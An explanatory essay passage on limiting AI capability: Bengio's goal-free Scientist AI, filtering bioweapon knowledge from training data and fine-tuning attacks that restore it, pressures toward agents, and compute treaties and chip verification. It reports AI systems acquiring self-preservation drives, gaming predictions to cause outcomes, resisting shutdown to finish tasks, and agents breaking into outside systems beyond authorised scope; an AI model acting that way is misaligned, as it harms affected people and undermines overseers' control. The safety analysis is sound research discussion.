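Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a more ambitious plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent needs intelligence, goals and means of acting on the world (*affordances*) to be dangerous. The paper proposes a *Scientist AI* that would be very intelligent but have no goals. It would output only its best estimate of how likely something is. One part of it would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

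Bengio and colleagues share the worry that language models could pick up a survival instinct and other human drives from human writing. They also point out that learning to imitate people wouldn't keep a machine at human level, because it learns from almost everyone's writing and many copies of it can work together.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might keep drives such as self-preservation out of an AI system. If someone writes that the Moon landings were faked, the system would treat it as a fact that the person made this claim, then estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Similarly, it would treat a sentence about wanting to live as evidence about the writer rather than as an example to copy.

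The training would also ignore the effects of the system's answers. Suppose a company rewards a forecasting system whenever its predictions about banks come true. The system might learn to predict a bank's collapse publicly, because frightened customers would then withdraw their money and cause it. Bengio and colleagues would train their predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. They call this *consequence invariance*.

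The predictor would also check whether its own answers were dangerous. It would compare p, the chance of harm if the system answers, with q, the chance if it stays silent:

excess risk = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)]

If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the excess risk is about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system would refuse to answer.

Bengio and colleagues then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They sort all possible predictors into bands, according to how well each does on the training objective, and prove under certain assumptions that:

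chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together. C is thought to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. But if C were a million, the limit would be 100%, which is useless. No one has measured either number for a real system, so the proof mainly shows what researchers need to find out.

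The proof also covers only one predictor on its own. It doesn't deal with deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for preparing the training data but don't yet have a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, says the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

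No one seems to have published results from a trained Scientist AI yet. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page instead tests whether ordinary language models notice when researchers disturb their internal workings. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for staff and computing power, and described Scientist AI as still in development.

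Even if Scientist AI works, a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting what happened, much as engineers do with chatbots. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this will take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards. They also expect people to use Scientist AI to check what agents do. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which an outer program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software update, and the predictor forecasts the consequences. The combined system would again be an agent, though a separate and possibly more honest predictor would assess its actions.

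### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Engineers could also let a machine think well but keep it from learning certain things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they removed documents on the dangerous topics from the training data.

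The researchers first used another AI model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple search then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final part and restored some, so only about 5% of the documents in that part were removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

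O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores 25%. But they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do quite well without knowing any biology. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general knowledge outside biology did not appear to decline.

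More impressively, the filtered models held up well when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and this usually undoes earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Each attack in the study took only about 17 hours on two chips, but an attacker also needs good training material, and the dataset and tests used here had cost their makers over $200,000.

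Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models the information directly. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and included each paper's summary with its question. The filtered models did well because they could still understand the summaries. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. An attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text could defeat every defence they tried. A machine with a web browser can look up much of what the filter removed, so filtering protects best when the facts are hard to find.

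These models were also small, and weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues didn't show that filtering would work on a much more capable model, which might be able to work out a missing fact from the chemistry and biology that remained in its training data.

Deleting text from training data doesn't reliably remove bad behaviour. Researchers who filtered out toxic writing sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts that appear in few documents, but not on general tendencies. This makes it a better defence against people who want to misuse a machine than against a machine with bad goals. By Omohundro's argument, a machine could work out for itself that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, even if every mention of that idea had been filtered out.

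### Why tools turn into agents

People may not want to keep their machines as tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful. Suppose a program can find a profitable trade every millisecond, but a person takes ten seconds to approve each one. The tool makes at most 360 trades an hour, while an agent could make 3.6 million, so the firm that removes the person will make more money.

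Branwen also thought that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and which part of a problem deserves more thought. If he is right, taking away a machine's agency also takes away some of its intelligence, so a machine that only answers questions is less likely to be brilliant. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can propose good experiments without being an agent. That may be true, but someone still has to run the experiments and give the predictor the results.

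Branwen was right about the direction companies would take, since the biggest ones have put enormous effort into agents. But the pressure to build agents is much weaker in some kinds of work. If a machine designs a drug in a minute and a chemist takes a week to check it, removing the chemist saves only a week in a process that takes years, because the drug still needs trials in patients. Laws can also hold back a more convenient product. Most countries require prescriptions for riskier medicines, even though many people would find it easier to buy them without one.

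It is harder to stop people from giving up control little by little. Someone who has to approve 500 actions a day will soon stop reading them. The machine then works as an agent, even if it is still called a tool, because the approvals only delay its actions.

### Weak machines against strong ones

A limited machine may also be too weak to compete with an unlimited one. If the limit left it as far behind in hacking or military planning as the best human chess players are behind the best chess programs, it would be little use against a machine whose makers had refused the limit. Andrew, Kevin Warwick's reviewer, expected loyal machines to help people against rebellious ones, but this is less reassuring if all the loyal machines have been made less intelligent on purpose.

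Most work doesn't involve defeating an opponent, so limited machines could do many jobs well enough that few customers would pay for something more dangerous. A translator doesn't have to defeat a better translator, and a hospital that can read its scans accurately doesn't need a machine that could also run a war. Where there is an attacker, the defender sometimes has advantages. A bank can disconnect a computer or keep its records on paper, which even a cleverer attacker can't easily get round.

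The choice of limit matters most when one machine guards another. A guard with human memory and human biases would miss much of what a cleverer agent did. A guard that didn't know any dangerous biology might let through an order for the ingredients of a weapon. Bengio's plan tries to avoid these failures by making the guard as intelligent as possible and removing only its goals. This makes it the most promising of these designs for protecting people from stronger machines, but also the furthest from primitive thinking and the most damaging if it regained goals.

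## Getting every company and country to keep the limit

Probably the most common objection to a limit is that a country that keeps it might lose to one that doesn't. President Trump made this point at a press conference on 20 November 2026, the day after he met China's leader, Xi Jinping. He told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI of every kind. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead".

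### The race as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose between racing towards superintelligence and holding back. Assume for now that neither thinks superintelligence is dangerous. If only one races, it scores 4, because it can dominate the other, which scores 1. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2, because they spend a fortune and neither gets ahead. In the table, A's score comes first.

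| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

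People who fear superintelligence would say that these scores leave out the main thing. Suppose it kills everyone with probability x, whoever builds it, and that extinction scores 0. Every score in which at least one country races then has to be multiplied by (1 − x). If x is 50%, the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

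If A is sure that B will hold back, A now does better by holding back too, with 3 instead of 2. But A should still race if it expects B to race. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to run after a passing hare. If q is the chance that B holds back, A should hold back when

3q + 0.5(1 − q) > 2q + 1(1 − q)

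which is true whenever q is more than one third. The countries don't need to trust each other completely, but they do need some reason to think the other will keep its word.

The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when 4(1 − x) falls below 3, which happens when x passes 25%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Someone who shared his estimate and treated such a catastrophe as extinction would still want to race under these scores, or be undecided at exactly 25%. But the scores are invented, and if winning alone were worth 3.2 instead of 4, the change would come at about 6%.

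The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is fairly small compared with the prize, and the two governments may disagree about that. If government A thinks the risk is 50% and government B thinks it is 5%, B will race even against a rival it trusts completely, and A, expecting this, will race too. To stop the race, A would have to convince B of the danger or make racing less attractive to it. Elon Musk has given a reason similar to A's for taking part, saying that other people would build superintelligence even without him.

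### When cheating stops paying

An agreement can make racing more expensive by punishing whoever breaks it. Suppose a cheat gains G if nobody notices, but gives up the gain and pays a penalty P if someone does. If the chance of detection is p, the cheat can expect to make

(1 − p) × G − p × P

This is below zero, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

p > G / (G + P)

Suppose a company expects to make $20 billion from a secret training run, but nothing if it is caught. To deter it, the chance of catching it has to be over 80% if the penalty is $5 billion, but just over 20% is enough if the penalty is $80 billion. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspections, which is one argument for the "corporate death penalty" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

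The formula assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain. If the cheat can keep it, the chance of being caught, p, has to be more than G/P, the gain divided by the penalty, to deter cheating. That is impossible if the penalty is smaller than the gain. A country that had already built a superintelligence might be able to ignore any penalty, so inspectors would have to catch it before it finished.

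Inspectors would at least have some time to find a secret project. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each month, they have a 46% chance of finding it within a year and a 71% chance within two. A project that takes only a week would be much harder to catch.

### What companies have done by themselves

Nobody has yet imposed penalties like these, so companies have had to restrain themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is how a player in a stag hunt behaves when it doubts that the others will cooperate.

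OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. These decisions involved some sacrifice, but the company mostly made them after things had already gone wrong.

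On 30 November, Amodei published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower progress. He announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, which Anthropic has moved from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety hadn't improved enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer and more secure, and that over 100 more employees are following them. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time.

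Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, Anthropic is giving up between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company did nothing for six weeks, it would make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before.

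Its competitors kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes.

Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October. Even this critic believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

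The same post mentions a longer and more damaging delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months. So companies sometimes hold back, even though in a simple prisoner's dilemma they wouldn't. But they have done it for weeks or months, on terms they set themselves, while a limit on machine intelligence would have to last for years.

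Amodei also thinks voluntary measures aren't enough. He wants Congress to pass a law based on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks before training a model, before using it themselves and before selling it, and must publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test models, and a regulator can block the release of a dangerous one.
3. Independent evaluators must have the same access inside a company as its employees, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
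4. Companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. The law must slow the development of the most powerful models, preferably by blocking any that reach a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety.

This would help with the race between American companies, because each would know that the others had to wait too. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people, but its statement doesn't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News.

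But an American law can't make Chinese companies wait. Two waits of 90 days could use up a six-month lead, though the real loss would be smaller because people and older models could keep working. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Anyone who wants to stop at a threshold has to find a way to include those states.

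### A draft treaty

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a full draft of such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country.

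The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement, and they could add other powerful states. Countries that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition could impose economic sanctions on those that refused.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so training either again would be illegal. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better methods can make a small training run more dangerous.

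Inspectors can't watch every computer, so Scher and colleagues concentrate on specialised AI chips. Under their proposal, nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Breaking the main limit with a legal set of chips would therefore be slow, though someone who managed to link ten such sets could do it in about ten weeks.

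To apply the cap, the coalition would have to do three things:

- **Find the chips that already exist.** Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity consumption, compulsory reports, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.
- **Track new chips** from the factory to a monitored building, so that nobody can smuggle them out on the way.
- **Watch what the chips do.** At first, inspectors would have constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might tell them whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one, so that they would need fewer visits.

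A country that broke the agreement would face the usual international pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to it. If these measures failed, the coalition could "disrupt" the dangerous project. Disruption might be fairly easy in a small country with one data centre, but attacking one in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The coalition's strongest threat is therefore least believable against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

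Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspectors might leak secrets, and that people would lose some benefits of better AI. They suggest introducing it in stages, which seems wise because governments could start counting chips long before they agreed to stop any training.

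### Finding a cheat

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at the verification methods in eight proposals for international agreements, including this one. They asked how well the methods would work if fewer and fewer chips were needed to break the rules.

The proposed checks are expected to work best on chips in monitored buildings. Inspectors can install tamper-proof cameras and measure the chips' power use and network traffic from outside. They can also repeat some of the work a company says it has done and compare the results. Suppose a company has lied about 5% of its work. If inspectors repeat 50 randomly chosen pieces and can always recognise a false one, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one lie. Some proposals also include chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. If the inspectors are still unsure, someone can turn off the power to the whole building.

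They also think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and three other companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could watch these factories, and governments could close any that inspectors couldn't watch. Koopmanschap and Barten say a secret factory for the best chips is not realistic today because it would have to be so large and complicated.

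The limit would be hardest to enforce on chips that someone has already hidden. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies, and the rest belong to small known owners and unknown ones. Epoch AI used only public information and was looking for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find many more.

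Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A centre of that size holds about 10,000 H100s. These chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours at full speed, or in less than three days at a more realistic 40% of full speed, so a monthly inspection could easily miss them. The same chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP proposed by Anthony Aguirre. A higher limit allows more dangerous models but is much harder to break in secret.

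The cap on groups of chips is even harder to enforce. Seventeen H100s would break it, and at one kilowatt each they use about as much electricity as two home chargers for electric cars. Satellites won't find them, and an electricity company wouldn't notice anything odd. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and on people who knew about the chips, and a small site leaves fewer records and involves fewer people.

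Despite this, two of the eight proposals, including Aguirre's, list no method for finding hidden chips. If inspectors can track every new chip, the problem should shrink as the hidden ones wear out. It would be smaller still if governments started tracking chips before they needed the treaty. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the methods are technically possible, not whether China and the United States would let each other's inspectors into their data centres. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, which exist in far greater numbers.

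### A ban that held and one that failed

Rival states have accepted limits before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them has deliberately carried out such a test since. Each could check on the others from a distance, because a test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive dust that drifts across borders.

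The three governments had also discussed banning underground tests, which are harder to detect. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviets offered two or three, and the treaty left underground tests out. The ban held partly because it required so little. All three countries went on testing underground, and the two superpowers built thousands more warheads. France and China never signed, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

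The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, one of Bill Joy's models for giving up dangerous technology, banned the development of a whole class of weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

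The Americans had stopped their own programme, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it. The stag hunt went wrong here because one side kept its promise but had no way of proving it to the other.

Other countries can see a very large data centre without anyone's permission, just as they can see a nuclear test in the atmosphere. A small group of chips, like a germ laboratory, fits into an ordinary building and has many innocent uses. If these comparisons are right, a limit that only a huge data centre could break would be much easier to keep than the one in the draft treaty, though countries would still have to agree that they wanted it.

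### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither the United States nor China seems close to agreeing to a limit on how capable AI may become. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's dangers and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

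Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement also would not stop either country from building a stronger model, as long as a person had to approve its attacks.

Trump told the other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said people had to be very careful with its "bad elements". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* contrasts this with the view of Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk". After the summit, Trump said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ban on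 training stronger models would very likely not meet that condition.

In public, China is more supportive of international rules. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. A treaty run by a council of two would fit badly with that position. Favouring rules in general is also easy, and Chinese officials haven't said in these statements what they would be willing to stop doing.

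The United States and China are competing over the chips that a treaty would have to track. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

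These restrictions may keep China behind for now, but they also encourage it to build its own chip industry. A treaty would then have to cover Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. If both governments expect to want a treaty one day, they have a reason to agree on one while few factories can make the best chips.

The warning channel is a modest step, but it could help. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. A government that knows more about what its companies are doing can more easily control them. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. But Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National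 Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the present relationship allows. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to stop.

### Who would control the enforcers

Some critics worry more about the people who would enforce a limit than about AI itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules only the richest companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition.

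David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation in October 2025, saying Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of its regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and thought the company's leaders sincerely believed what they said. They may well be sincere, but a sincere company can still write rules that suit it. Amodei's proposal at least lets American states set stricter standards and keeps companies liable for the harm they do, neither of which obviously favours Anthropic.

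An international agreement would concentrate power much more than an American law would. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide who in the world could train a powerful model, and would know where nearly every advanced chip was. If chips needed a licence to run, whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's hospitals or newspapers along with its research. Officials might also be tempted to exempt their own armies. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the risk is greater if nothing changes.

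A race could also concentrate power, which supports the case for a limit. If Trump is right that whoever wins the race wins everything, the winner will have more power than any inspector, and nobody will have agreed to it. A power to forbid certain training runs is also narrower than a power to tell people what to do. The draft treaty lets the United States and China each check compliance independently, so neither has to trust a single agency. This protects them from each other, but gives much less protection to other countries or to American and Chinese citizens.

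How much power enforcers need depends largely on how low the limit is. Stopping training runs that take 100,000 chips means watching a few dozen companies and some enormous buildings, but if the limit bars anyone from keeping 17 chips together, enforcers need the right to enter universities, small businesses and private houses.

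## How better methods weaken a limit on computing power

Even if every country kept to a limit on training compute, models trained within it would keep improving. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. It does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A limit just high enough to allow GPT-3 would have allowed gpt-oss-20b too.

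*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much ability a given amount of training compute produces. It rises when engineers find a better design for a model, a better way to train it or better text to train it on. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found a 44-fold gain in efficiency for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. They thought this might be a large underestimate, because it leaves out the work that first made an ability possible.

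### How long a ceiling would last

*Effective compute* combines the amount of computing with the quality of the methods:

effective compute = C × gᵗ

A training run that uses C FLOP t years from now will achieve as much as one of C × gᵗ FLOP would today, where g is the factor by which efficiency rises each year. If g is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now will achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would today.

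Suppose the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect today. A model trained at the ceiling would use 1/500 as much computation as one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly what Grok 4 took. If better methods divide the computation needed for a given level of ability by g each year, a legal model could match the larger one after ln 500 ÷ ln g years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts g at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6. Aaron Scher, who helped draft the treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the two fastest rates in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

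| Gain in efficiency per year | Source | Time to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 years |

Even 5.7 years is short for a treaty that might have to last for decades. But Grok 4 did not wipe out humanity, and nobody knows how far above it the threshold for danger lies. If a dangerous model needs 500 times Grok 4's effective compute, all the times in the table double.

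### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied only the pretraining of language models from 2012 to 2023. Companies have since learned to get much more out of the later stages of training, so their estimate of 3 is probably too low for recent models. It is very uncertain even for pretraining, where Epoch AI, using newer data, gives a range of 1.5 to 64.

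*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one score, and assumes that the score rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

score = k × ln(compute) + b

In this formula, k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, efficiency rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k is estimated from just three families of Meta's Llama models, and using each family alone gives yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20.

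Scher measured how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, he tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach it so far. The yearly reduction in that minimum ranged from about 2-fold at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more was close to 60-fold.

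An annual gain of 30,000 times is hard to believe. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that the figure arose partly because Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level of capability, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Methods had not improved that much in a week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and one large Llama model, the average fell to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. A critic in the online discussion added that developers increasingly train their models to do well on this kind of test, but agreed that 3 was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. Scher's own best guess was 20, with a range of 2 to 200, and Epoch AI's was 10, with a range of 2 to 50.

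The speed at which developers catch up is the right measure for predicting when a legal model will match Grok 4. Catching up is easier than advancing, partly because developers can copy ideas that already work and train small models on the answers of large ones. Under a ceiling, they would run out of stronger models to copy, so progress beyond the best existing models would probably be slower than progress up to them.

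### Whether progress would continue under a ceiling

All these rates come from years when companies were using more and more computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the apparent improvement in methods came from this growth.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade or so. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than nine-tenths. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amounts of compute used for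 training in 2023, and estimated that even an early Transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM.

A company that trained a bigger Transformer every year would seem to be improving its methods relative to an LSTM, even without any new ideas. Under a fixed limit on computing power, this source of progress would stop. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains that the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining improvements amount to only a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years. At that pace, closing a 500-fold gap would take about 70 years.

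Seventy years is surely too long, since the study leaves out the later stages of training and most improvements in data. Its largest model also had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the models it tested. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in data on published models and found it negligible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why past improvements worked best at large scale: researchers expected to use more compute, so they developed methods to suit it. Under a ceiling, they would presumably look for methods that suit smaller runs. This seems likely, but they might not find equally good ones.

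Better data could also weaken the limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and text collections of different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with only 3.7 times for better model designs. Overall efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, closing a 500-fold gap would take nearly 14 years. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the treaty's ceiling, and they didn't test data written by other models. They also point out that developers will eventually gain little from filtering the same web pages again.

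Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the methods, E is the computing power available for experiments, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain gets harder as the methods improve. Suppose β is 1, methods have been improving threefold a year, and E then stops growing. A then rises by the same amount each year, and after ten years the methods are 12 times better, compared with 59,000 times if the threefold growth had continued. The model assumes that adding researchers, whether human or artificial, makes no difference, so it doesn't cover the case where AI systems do the research much better than people.

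A ceiling on training runs wouldn't necessarily limit experiments, because a company could run thousands of small ones. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models. About half needed no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 16 H100s that the treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring could run them in 42 minutes at full speed. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

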